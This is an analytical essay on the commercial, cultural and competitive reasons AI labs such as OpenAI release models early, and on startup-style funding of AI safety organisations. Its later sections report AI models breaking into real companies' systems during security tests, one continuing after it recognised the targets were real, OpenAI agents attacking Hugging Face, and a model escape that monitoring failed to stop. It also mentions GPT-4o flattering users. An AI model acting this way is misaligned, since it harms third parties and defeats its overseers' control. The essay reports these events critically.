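OpenAI's executives gave both scientific and commercial reasons for launching ChatGPT in November 2022. The journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reconstructed the decision a year later in *The Atlantic*, and Hao covered it again in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 when staff heard a rumor that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. The leadership gave employees a few weeks to launch a chatbot first, using an older model, GPT-3.5.

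OpenAI executives called the launch of ChatGPT a "low-key research preview". They said it would show how people used a chatbot, which would help with GPT-4, and that it fitted the company's policy of letting the public get used to AI gradually. Some, including Sam Altman, also said that OpenAI needed to start the data flywheel, in which data from users improves the product and the better product attracts more users.

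Some employees worried that OpenAI had taken on too much, and its tool for monitoring how people used its products was unfinished. Others expected few problems because the company had already tested GPT-3.5 extensively. Employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, according to the *Atlantic* article that Willison (2023) quotes. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people had used it within five days. Many employees, including some in safety roles, did not know that ChatGPT had launched.

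Given the low guesses, OpenAI probably did not expect to make a lot of money quickly from ChatGPT, which was free. The guesses also help explain why it prepared so little. But a company that releases a product mainly to learn about its safety would normally tell its safety staff and finish the monitoring tool first. The hurry fits the rumor about Anthropic better than it fits a research plan.

OpenAI rushed to release before Anthropic because of a rumor that was half right. Anthropic already had Claude but had chosen to hold it back.

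### Two resignations

Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment and, with Ilya Sutskever, a team that studied how to control superintelligent AI. He resigned in May 2024. In his farewell posts he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He also wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities for some time and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

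Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups, then set up a safety and security committee. Leike joined Anthropic within the month. Anthropic also sells models, so he evidently did not object to products as such.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI until April 2024, says in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that the views people find reasonable inside a company depend on what most colleagues think and on the incentives they share. He therefore finds it unsurprising when each company concludes that humanity would benefit if it won the race to AGI. His explanation does not require anyone to be dishonest. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

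Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had helped shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned in February 2026, the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained her decision in a New York Times essay, reprinted in DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She does not consider advertising unethical, and accepts that it can fund access for people who cannot afford a subscription. She worries that users have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, partly because they thought it had nothing to sell them.

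OpenAI's principles address part of this concern. The company promised to label the advertisements clearly, place them below the answers and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT writes. It also has a principle against increasing people's use of the product solely to earn more from advertising. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these rules, but feared that later ones would not, because the revenue would give OpenAI a reason to relax them. She noted that Facebook had once promised to let users vote on policy changes and later dropped the votes. She wanted a board that included independent experts and users' representatives and had binding power over how OpenAI uses conversations for advertising.

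Her prediction has not yet been confirmed or refuted. OpenAI said in late 2026 that advertising was bringing in $3 billion a year and that it planned to show advertisements more widely. Anthropic avoids this conflict, and wrote in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that Claude "remains ad-free".

### How much money is at stake

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, has given some of the company's revenue figures on the record, while others come from unnamed people.

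| Period | Annualized revenue | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6 billion | Friar |
| 2025 | Over $20 billion | Friar |
| September 2026, first reports | About $70 billion | Unnamed people, based on information given to investors |
| September 2026, corrected | Close to $50 billion | Documents for investors, then Friar in November |
| November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed people |

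Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples* gives Friar's first two figures. The correction came in October, when the Financial Times cited the investor documents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). An unnamed person told CNBC that the higher number, which CNBC put at $68 billion, had included gross revenue from partnerships. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports instead that investors had applied 70% growth to an earlier figure of $40 billion, which also gives $68 billion.

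The November figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). One of the Journal's sources said the figure was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook. Reuters says in *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* that it could not immediately verify the report.

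OpenAI has also committed to spending about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, according to the Journal. Spread evenly over four years, that would be about $188 billion a year, nearly four times its current annualized revenue. This gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep releasing products. But the company said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it could afford to delay a launch.

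### A policy can pay and still be right

Iterative deployment may make AI safer even if the company doing it profits, just as a vaccine may work even though its maker profits from selling it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages before it had a commercial product, so its revenue cannot explain where its policy of iterative deployment came from. Anthropic openly makes revenue part of its safety plan.

A company's financial interest is a reason to check its claims more carefully, particularly when it judges its own evidence. That interest also makes an ordinary launch weak evidence of the company's motive. Decisions that cost it money are more informative. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company that cares only about revenue would launch a certain model 95% of the time, and one that cares only about safety would launch it 80% of the time. An observer who initially thought the two motives equally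 likely would, after seeing a launch, put the chance of the revenue motive at only 54%. If the company withheld the model, the observer would put the chance of the safety motive at 80%.

### Four tests of motive

One test of a lab's motive is whether it slows releases once it has learned what it wanted to, even though revenue continues. A lab that releases a model to learn has less reason to expand the release after that point. Outsiders can rarely apply this test, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not usually announce what they hope to learn from a launch or when they will have learned it. By February 2026 OpenAI had shipped more than 20 model updates in a year, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, a pace consistent with seeking either data or revenue.

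The best evidence in OpenAI's favor is that it gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. In September Altman also said it was "an ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety concerns. These decisions had a cost, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems, because many businesses would refuse to buy a model that exceeds its authorized limits, and OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Terra in October and GPT-6.2 by December.

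OpenAI has a fairly good record of publishing its findings. It has published accounts of misuse, flattery, users in distress and the attack on Hugging Face. Several of these followed public complaints, a lawsuit or a victim's own disclosure, when it would have been hard to stay silent. Its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning is stronger evidence of its willingness to publish, because nobody outside the company could have calculated it.

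However, Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" in 2024 on employees who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. The spokesperson replied that OpenAI welcomes rigorous debate, but did not directly address his claim. Outsiders could check it if the company kept a list of completed safety studies and gave a reason for each one it withheld.

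OpenAI has sometimes, but not always, applied the lessons of earlier use before widening access. It waited for outside research before releasing each larger version of GPT-2, and in 2026 it strengthened the safeguards on a long-running model before letting staff use it again. But it opened ChatGPT to everyone at once, and launched GPT-5 while it was still working on better tests for emotional distress.

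OpenAI could do better with advertising. Before showing ads to more people, it could report publicly whether they have changed ChatGPT's answers or how long people use it, and let an outside reviewer check the findings.

Leike's complaint about computing power suggests that OpenAI did not always serve its safety researchers as well as its paying users in 2024, although he gave no figures. The outside assessors that OpenAI appointed in November have access that customers lack, but the company decides how much access each assessor needs.

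Anthropic's 2024 consumer terms prohibited automated use except through the API or with the company's permission. This protected the service from people who would copy its data in bulk, but it also meant that an independent researcher who wanted to run 10,000 test conversations with the chatbot, exactly as the public saw it, had to ask Anthropic first. Treating researchers and customers identically would make little sense because they need different things. More useful measures than equal access would be the share of computing power that goes to safety research and how many days before a launch outside testers receive the final model.

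## Is iterative deployment a product of Silicon Valley culture?

Money is only one possible reason OpenAI releases models early. David Robinson, who resigned from its safety team, blames its culture. The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" on October 3, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Robinson wants people to look "deeper than specific rules or new laws", as quoted in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*.

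### Robinson's argument

Robinson writes that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the scale of these failures is growing as systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). If one in ten launches goes seriously wrong, a company that makes 20 launches a year should expect two serious failures a year and has only a 12% chance of avoiding them. If the damage from a typical failure doubles every year, the company must also halve its failure rate every year to keep the expected damage constant.

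He traces the method to the people who use it. Mint quotes him as writing that they succeeded through "extreme confidence", so their approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism" that they can solve problems as they arise. Ifeng's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) explains that one of his examples is the September escape at OpenAI. The monitoring system was designed to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff.

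Robinson's best-known sentence, that the time for trial and error is over, is conditional. It begins "If this is the situation", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. The situation is one that Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, had warned about: a real risk that people could soon lose control of AI irreversibly. Someone who thinks Christiano is wrong about the risk can therefore accept much of the essay and still defend trial and error.

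Robinson also told NPR that iterative deployment "worked well when we were dealing with chatbots" (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). That is generous, given what happened to some ChatGPT users in distress, but it clarifies his complaint, which is that OpenAI formed the habit with chatbots and kept it after its products began to take actions.

A safety staffer who quit OpenAI wants AI labs to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, where a tired mechanic can check the wrong box without causing a crash. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he writes, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In three and a half years at OpenAI, he never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or managing risks to the financial system.

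This is his most specific evidence about culture. Even if he knew the careers of 300 randomly chosen colleagues and none had that background, about 1% of the staff could still have it, or 30 people in a company of 3,000. But he worked on safety, where such people were most likely to be. OpenAI had at least drawn on outside expertise of this kind before he arrived. In 2022 Heidy Khlaaf, the specialist in safety-critical software, wrote a hazard analysis of code-writing models with several OpenAI researchers.

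According to Constantin, OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also repeated that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The reply addresses the missing safeguards but not Robinson's explanation of why they were missing.

Many readers attacked his motives instead. On the technology forum Hacker News, some suggested he had developed a conscience after making his money, while others answered that people without money cannot afford to speak out. His wealth is irrelevant to whether OpenAI hired nuclear engineers. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought it nearly impossible to change OpenAI's thinking from inside because the company moved so fast.

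### How the Valley could have shaped OpenAI

Sam Altman learned to build companies at Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that gives young startups money and advice in exchange for shares. His first company, Loopt, joined the firm's first group of startups in 2005, and he was president of Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. Paul Graham, one of Y Combinator's founders, put "Release early" first in a 2006 list of lessons for startups, and Altman gave founders similar advice. When OpenAI started in 2015, Y Combinator's research arm was among its announced backers.

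But Altman did not apply this advice to powerful AI. In a March 2015 blog post, while running Y Combinator, he proposed that governments require developers to work on isolated computers beyond a certain point and to let outsiders review parts of their code. OpenAI did not decide to train its frontier models without live internet access until 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman's background alone therefore cannot explain why the company took so long.

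Altman's personal conduct may matter as much as his training. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarizes an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. It describes Altman as "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency" shortly before the board removed him in 2023. If his habits are the cause, Silicon Valley as a whole is not to blame.

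Calvin French-Owen, a software engineer who co-founded Segment, a data company that went through Y Combinator, described OpenAI's pace in a 2025 blog post after about a year at the company. OpenAI grew from about 1,000 to 3,000 employees in a year, and staff could start projects without waiting for permission, according to Particle.news' *Former OpenAI Engineer Details Chaotic Slack-Driven Culture, Prompting Fresh Scrutiny*. His team built and launched Codex, a coding agent, in seven weeks, often working past 11 p.m. and on weekends. When he first asked about the next quarter's plan, colleagues told him there wasn't one.

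French-Owen admired much of this and compared OpenAI with the early years of Meta, where many OpenAI engineers had worked. He also wrote that more people worked on safety than outsiders might guess, mostly on practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons. His account is good evidence of how fast OpenAI builds products, but weaker evidence of how it tests models. Codex used a version of a model OpenAI had already developed, so the seven weeks do not include all the work on its safety.

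The idea that Silicon Valley has an ideology is much older than OpenAI. In "The Californian Ideology" (1995), the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described a mixture of San Francisco's counterculture and the ambitions of high-tech entrepreneurs. Its believers expected technology to free individuals and wanted governments not to interfere. Barbrook and Cameron objected that public money had paid for much of the early work on computers and the internet, and that the French state had put Minitel, a national online service, into millions of homes.

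Their essay helps explain why some founders resent having to ask permission. Uber, for example, tested cars in San Francisco without a permit. The essay fits OpenAI less well, because Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 to require licenses for the most capable models. A skeptic could answer that licensing also keeps out smaller rivals. Silicon Valley is also divided over AI. Dario Amodei wants the industry to slow down, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called his concerns a "distraction", Tom's Hardware reports.

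In a 2024 paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who used to work at Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres blame the pursuit of AGI on a different set of beliefs, those of related movements including transhumanism, rationalism and longtermism. They argue that engineers cannot test AGI properly because it is an "unscoped" system, supposed to do anything for anyone. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

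The engineering argument is strong and fits the problem that a language model has no complete specification. The historical argument explains why people want to build AGI better than it explains why they release it early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the rationalists, shares the labs' interest in superintelligence but thinks developers cannot safely learn by trial and error.

### Rival explanations

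Three other explanations do not depend on where a company is based. Each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | Why a lab would release early | What to expect if it is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Valley culture | Its founders and staff learned to launch first and repair later | Labs elsewhere release differently, and the habit lasts after it stops being useful |
| Competition | A rival could take its users, staff and investors | Labs anywhere hurry when a rival appears |
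| Belief in continuous progress | Each system teaches lessons about the next | Releases change when the lab's beliefs change |
| Computer-security practice | Defenders need time to prepare | Access widens in steps that match what defenders need |

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. OpenAI cited cybersecurity's debates about responsible publication when it withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019, so security's influence on AI release decisions is unusually well documented. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview.

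The comparison with security disclosure is limited because a software maker can use the 90 days before disclosure to write a patch that removes the flaw, but no patch could stop people from writing spam with GPT-2. Security practice is also a better explanation for OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in steps than for its release of ChatGPT to everyone at once.

### London, Paris and Hangzhou

In 2022, London AI companies were not consistently more cautious about releases than OpenAI, in San Francisco. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, described a chatbot called Sparrow that September and never released it to the public, while OpenAI launched ChatGPT two months later. That contrast fits the cultural explanation, but another London company, Stability AI, had released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August and let anyone download its weights. OpenAI was more cautious with its own image generator,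 DALL·E 2, which still had a waiting list at the time.

In Paris, Mistral released its first model in September 2023 by posting a download link on social media, and acknowledged that the model had no moderation mechanisms. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. A Chinese hedge fund had paid for DeepSeek's research, so the company needed customers less than most startups do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer that open source was more a cultural practice than a commercial one.

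AI labs outside Silicon Valley also release models early. Those that published their weights did not copy OpenAI's doctrine of iterative deployment, however, because they could not recall the weights. Since 2023, China has required many public chatbot services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, so a company's launch plan there may reflect what officials allow more than what its founders prefer.

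The cultural explanation could still hold if Silicon Valley's culture has spread to other countries. Mistral's founders had worked for DeepMind and Meta, and a Silicon Valley investment firm led their first funding round. Programmers around the world also share habits from open-source software development. But if every lab that releases early counts as part of Silicon Valley's culture, no comparison between countries could provide evidence against the explanation.

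Google offers a better test because its location did not change. By 2021 the company, based in Mountain View in Silicon Valley, had a capable chatbot called LaMDA. Its leaders held back a general release, citing safety and Google's reputation, and two of the researchers behind LaMDA left to found a chatbot company. Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and opened it to users in March 2023. Google's culture is unlikely to have changed that much in a few months, so competition is a more likely explanation for the release.

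The journalist Sebastian Mallaby describes a similar pattern across labs in Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. He says DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety, OpenAI's founders wanted to be safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic's wanted to be safer than OpenAI. All three labs still pressed ahead. Mallaby attributes this to a human willingness to accept technological risk, but that willingness is too general to explain why Google waited in 2022 and hurried in 2023.

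### When OpenAI's people, money and beliefs changed

OpenAI has lost many of the people who might have slowed it down. Goldman reported that nearly half of its staff working on AGI safety had left by August 2024. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* lists later departures and says OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the company also split up its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied disbanding that team and said its research leaders all reported to the head of safety.

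The attack on Hugging Face seems to have changed OpenAI's practice more than the departure of cautious employees did. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI became hastier as they left. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4, though OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient. But in 2026, after most of those early safety leaders had left, OpenAI paused training twice and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which would be surprising if cautious employees had been its main restraint.

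The effect of funding is also mixed. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, partway through the staged release of GPT-2, and OpenAI carried on with the remaining stages. A year later, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its API and gave three plausible reasons: selling access would pay for research, small companies could not easily run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off people who misused it.

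Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still gives more than one reason for deployment. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz, he says that OpenAI had deployed its technology to "help sustain the business" and to get practice at having an effect in the real world. He adds that OpenAI now needs to see how people use its models at work to develop them further. This is closer to Ries's product loop than to a safety argument, although a company can learn about both its product and its safety from the same users.

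Belief in continuous progress poorly explains why OpenAI began releasing models in steps. If OpenAI still expected a sudden jump in 2019, as it says, it was already releasing models this way before it adopted the belief it now uses to justify the practice. If Miles Brundage is right that no such expectation affected GPT-2, the belief may not have changed much. In either case, security practice better explains the early staged releases. The belief may still have helped OpenAI defend the policy to its staff and keep it for later models.

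### Silicon Valley hardware under regulation

Silicon Valley companies also make medical products, and the law can require them to prove their claims before release. Apple could have sent its electrocardiogram app to every compatible watch in a day, but it waited for regulators. The FDA cleared the app in September 2018, and Apple released it in the United States that December and in Europe the following March.

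The genetic testing company 23andMe sold health reports based on customers' saliva for several years without the FDA's approval. In November 2013 the agency ordered it to stop marketing them, and the company stopped offering health reports to new American customers. In February 2015 it won approval for a test for Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disease, and it later won approval for other tests. 23andMe changed its release policy within months because a regulator enforced the rules.

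Elon Musk's companies have worked under both self-certification and prior approval. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and Tesla let customers try unfinished driving software on public streets. Neuralink, the brain implant company Musk co-founded, needed the FDA's permission before it could operate on anyone, and it waited for that permission despite his well-known impatience. According to Reuters, the FDA rejected its first application in 2022. The agency approved a trial in May 2023, and the first patient received an implant the following January.

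These cases count against the idea that people from Silicon Valley can work only by iterative deployment. They do not show whether culture or competition explains the practice, because a company racing its rivals would also obey a rule that it expected regulators to enforce. Some companies, such as Uber and Theranos, have instead looked for a more lenient state or an exemption.

### Why the explanation matters

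Competition best explains when labs release their models, since Google and OpenAI both hurried because of a rival. Security practice is the best-documented source of staged release. Culture may explain how much preparation employees consider enough and whom they think of hiring. Belief in continuous progress has the weakest support as an original cause. But nobody can say how much each cause contributes, because the few labs involved hire one another's staff and watch one another's launches, so they are not independent cases.

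The remedy depends on whether competition or culture is the main cause. If it is competition, a careful lab will lose ground unless its rivals have to follow the same rules. If it is culture, a lab could improve a great deal on its own. Robinson's complaint suggests that OpenAI could test this fairly cheaply by hiring a dozen people from aviation and nuclear power and giving them the authority to delay a launch. If they often used that authority and the company accepted the delays while its rivals kept releasing models, culture would have mattered more than competition. If executives overruled them whenever a rival was about to launch, hiring alone would not be enough.

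## Safety organizations built like startups

Some people who work on AI safety learned to build organizations at Y Combinator, as Sam Altman did. The careers charity 80,000 Hours went through the startup accelerator while he was running it, and several companies that test or study AI models have raised money from Silicon Valley investors.

An organization can borrow a startup's funding, form or method without borrowing the other two. In startup funding, a backer funds many projects and expects a few large successes to make up for the failures. The form includes founders, incubators, shares and fast growth. The method is to release something early and correct it while it is in use. David Robinson's complaint about trial and error at OpenAI was about the method.

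### Why a funder accepts failed grants

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, called its approach "hits-based giving." It was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected benefit was high enough. It compared this to venture capital, where a few huge successes account for most of the returns. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

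Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths with another $1 million grant that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so the funder considers them equally good. If success would prevent 10,000 deaths instead, the risky grant would prevent twice as many deaths on average as the certain one.

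| How the funder spends $20 million | Average deaths prevented | Chance of preventing none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 grants, each certain to prevent 500 deaths | 10,000 | 0% |
| 20 grants, each with a 10% chance of preventing 10,000 deaths | 20,000 | 12% |

On average, 18 of the 20 risky grants fail. A funder that refused any grant likely to fail would give up half the expected benefit. With 50 risky grants, the chance that all fail drops to about 0.5%. But this assumes the grants succeed or fail independently. If they all depend on the same mistaken idea about how AI will develop, they will fail together.

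Coefficient Giving's successes include early support for David Baker's work on designing proteins with machine learning, which helped him win a Nobel Prize in 2024. Its disappointments include research on genetically altering mosquitoes to fight malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. The organization now expects many of its grants to do about as well as planned, which sounds less like venture capital than its 2016 essay did.

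A few famous successes cannot show that the approach works. A funder whose grants succeeded 2% of the time would still have a 64% chance of at least one success among 50 grants. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, proposed studying how often such grants succeed. Counting successes is especially difficult in AI safety, where success may mean that a catastrophe does not happen.

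Coefficient Giving has nevertheless increased its spending on AI safety quickly. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute.

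### Charities with growth targets

80,000 Hours joined Y Combinator in June 2015. Companies in the program received $120,000 for a 7% stake, while nonprofits received a $100,000 donation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Silicon Valley Incubator Favors Nonprofits With Sustainable Funding*. Altman thought most nonprofits should look "a little bit more like for-profit companies" and focus intensely on growth. The charity mentions discussing its strategy with him in *What's it like being a nonprofit in Y Combinator?* (2015).

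80,000 Hours wanted more people to move into careers that do a lot of good, but such changes take a long time to show up. It therefore tried to increase the time people spent reading its website by at least 10% a week, which would compound to about 142-fold growth in a year. The charity also shifted from coaching to online articles, which could reach more people without more staff. Reading time rose from 50 hours a day to 170 in about two months. MacAskill (2017), in *Why nonprofits should apply to Y Combinator*, reports that the charity's key metric grew twelvefold over the following year.

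Reading time has the same weakness as the thumbs-up ratings that led GPT-4o to flatter people, since readers may enjoy bad advice. 80,000 Hours could check reading time against the number of people who changed their career plans, but a new AI safety organization may have no comparable measure. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns prospective founders that revenue will not necessarily track the good they do and that an avoided catastrophe is almost impossible to measure.

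Those founders are applying to Project Tailwind, which uses much of the vocabulary of venture capital. It offers "pre-seed" grants of $200,000 to $2 million, "seed" grants of up to $20 million, and "scale" grants that can exceed $200 million. Applicants make a short pitch, and anyone who refers a successful founder can earn a bounty. Coefficient Giving will consider funding a for-profit company only if it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

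Other investors want a financial return as well. Geoff Ralston, who succeeded Altman as president of Y Combinator, started the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund in 2025 to back young safety companies. Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit incubator, helps people start AI safety research organizations.

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* justifies this approach by pointing to aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and says that AI had nothing like them until recently. The comparison is good, but aviation's institutions have legal powers. The NTSB can demand evidence after a crash, while a startup can investigate an AI lab only with the lab's permission.

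The UK government tried to combine public authority with a startup's speed. In September 2023 its Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute, described itself as a "start-up inside government". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology entrepreneur and investor. The institute recruited researchers from leading labs, but it has no shareholders or need for customers, so a lab cannot threaten its income. It still needs the labs' cooperation to test their models before release, and it cannot forbid a launch.

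### Companies that sell safety

Goodfire develops interpretability tools, which let people study and change the inner workings of AI models. It is a public benefit corporation, according to Venture Capital Access Online. Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025 in a round that included Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Later in 2026, OpenAI considered buying it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why the company's models had caused security breaches.

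Buying Goodfire might have given OpenAI better tools when it badly needed them. But Goodfire's researchers would have worked for a company whose models they might otherwise have examined independently, and Goodfire's other customers might have lost a supplier. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, but that does not prevent a sale, and investors who had valued it at $1.25 billion would have had a strong reason to accept four times as much.

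Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, started in 2023, sponsored by a nonprofit. It is now one of the assessors working inside OpenAI, so it also depends on a lab for access.

Irregular tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks and how well they resist them. It started in 2023 as Pattern Labs. The venture capital firm Sequoia invested $30 million, then joined a second round of about $50 million a few weeks later, according to CTech. *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025) cites a source who valued the company at $450 million. Irregular has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government. Sequoia's *Partnering with Irregular* reports that customers praise the company's "unmatched pace". Sequoia had also invested in OpenAI, so it has a financial interest in both Irregular and a lab whose models Irregular tests.

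### Four labs and one testing firm

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google gained improper access to outside systems in incidents linked to Irregular's tests. These incidents were separate from OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Google's cases happened in May but became public only on September 18, when The Wall Street Journal reported and Google confirmed them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes an exercise in which Google's Gemini model had to retrieve information from a fictional company. The company shared its name with a real one, and Gemini ended up breaking into the systems of three real companies.

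The parties' accounts differ mainly in what they emphasize:

| Party | Its account |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini thought the websites were part of the test and stopped in all three cases. This was not misalignment, and Google did not need to announce it |
| Irregular | Gemini was not supposed to have internet access, but the connection was available by mistake. The same security problems affected several labs, and Irregular has fixed all those it knows of |
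| Meta | Its model did not escape from a secure test environment or carry out an advanced cyberattack |
| Anthropic | Its tests were misconfigured |
| An unnamed source quoted by Axios | The labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards |

TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* describes Gemini as bypassing the safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with Irregular's statement that the internet connection had been left available. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Anthropic's Claude, unlike Gemini, continued after recognizing that it had reached real companies.

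Google can fairly take some credit for Gemini stopping, but by then the model had already entered other companies' systems. Its training limited the damage but did not prevent the break-ins. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Google told the affected companies, and a spokesperson said it had also notified authorities. Google has a weaker case for staying publicly silent, because other labs and testing firms could have learned from the mistake even if Gemini had behaved perfectly.

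Irregular told the labs about the problem in late July, more than two months after Gemini's break-ins. Anthropic's earliest breach had happened in April, so a prompt warning to everyone using similar tests might have protected the companies that Gemini entered in May. In aviation, an investigator can alert every airline after one accident, but Irregular's clients had no independent body to do that.

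The episode supports some of the concerns about startups. A young company working quickly for several labs can repeat one mistake in all their tests. Its clients may prefer to keep an embarrassing incident quiet, and a tester that needs their business has little reason to object. But the attack on Hugging Face came from tests that OpenAI ran itself, and Google had enough staff to check Irregular's arrangements. Moving the tests to a large, established organization would not have guaranteed better safeguards.

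### What slower organizations gain and lose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found in 2000, worked for years on the mathematical theory of AI alignment. In 2018 it decided to keep most new research private by default, almost the opposite of the startup practice of releasing early. Although it didn't work like a startup, it accepted several million dollars from Open Philanthropy, a "hits-based" funder that backs risky projects in the hope that a few will succeed greatly. At the end of 2020 MIRI said that the research program it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and it later turned mainly to policy and public communication. MIRI's patient approach avoided some risks but did not produce the theory that Yudkowsky thinks developers need.

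University groups can also take funding from such a donor without becoming startups. Baker's laboratory is at the University of Washington, and Open Philanthropy helped start a center for AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Tenured professors can criticize an AI lab without losing their jobs, and their universities do not expect them to sell anything. But a doctoral thesis may take five years, and by then the models studied in its first chapter will be long out of date.

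Universities can be obstructive as well as slow. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, an early center for research on AI risk, said the faculty it belonged to had stopped it from raising money and hiring, starting in 2020. It closed in 2024. An independent charity with the same staff and donors could have kept recruiting.

Independent organizations can also compete better for staff. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that some people the organization tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at an AI company. Few universities or government departments can offer close to that much. The letter also describes an early, speculative grant of $250,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2019 to a summer program some students were running as a side project. The program became MATS, which now trains around 100 researchers at a time and reports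 that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security.

Donations can let a safety group operate without selling to the labs. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, is due to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving over two years. But relying on one donor creates a different dependence, and Coefficient Giving's money has some ties to the industry because Moskovitz, who funds it, was an early investor in Anthropic.

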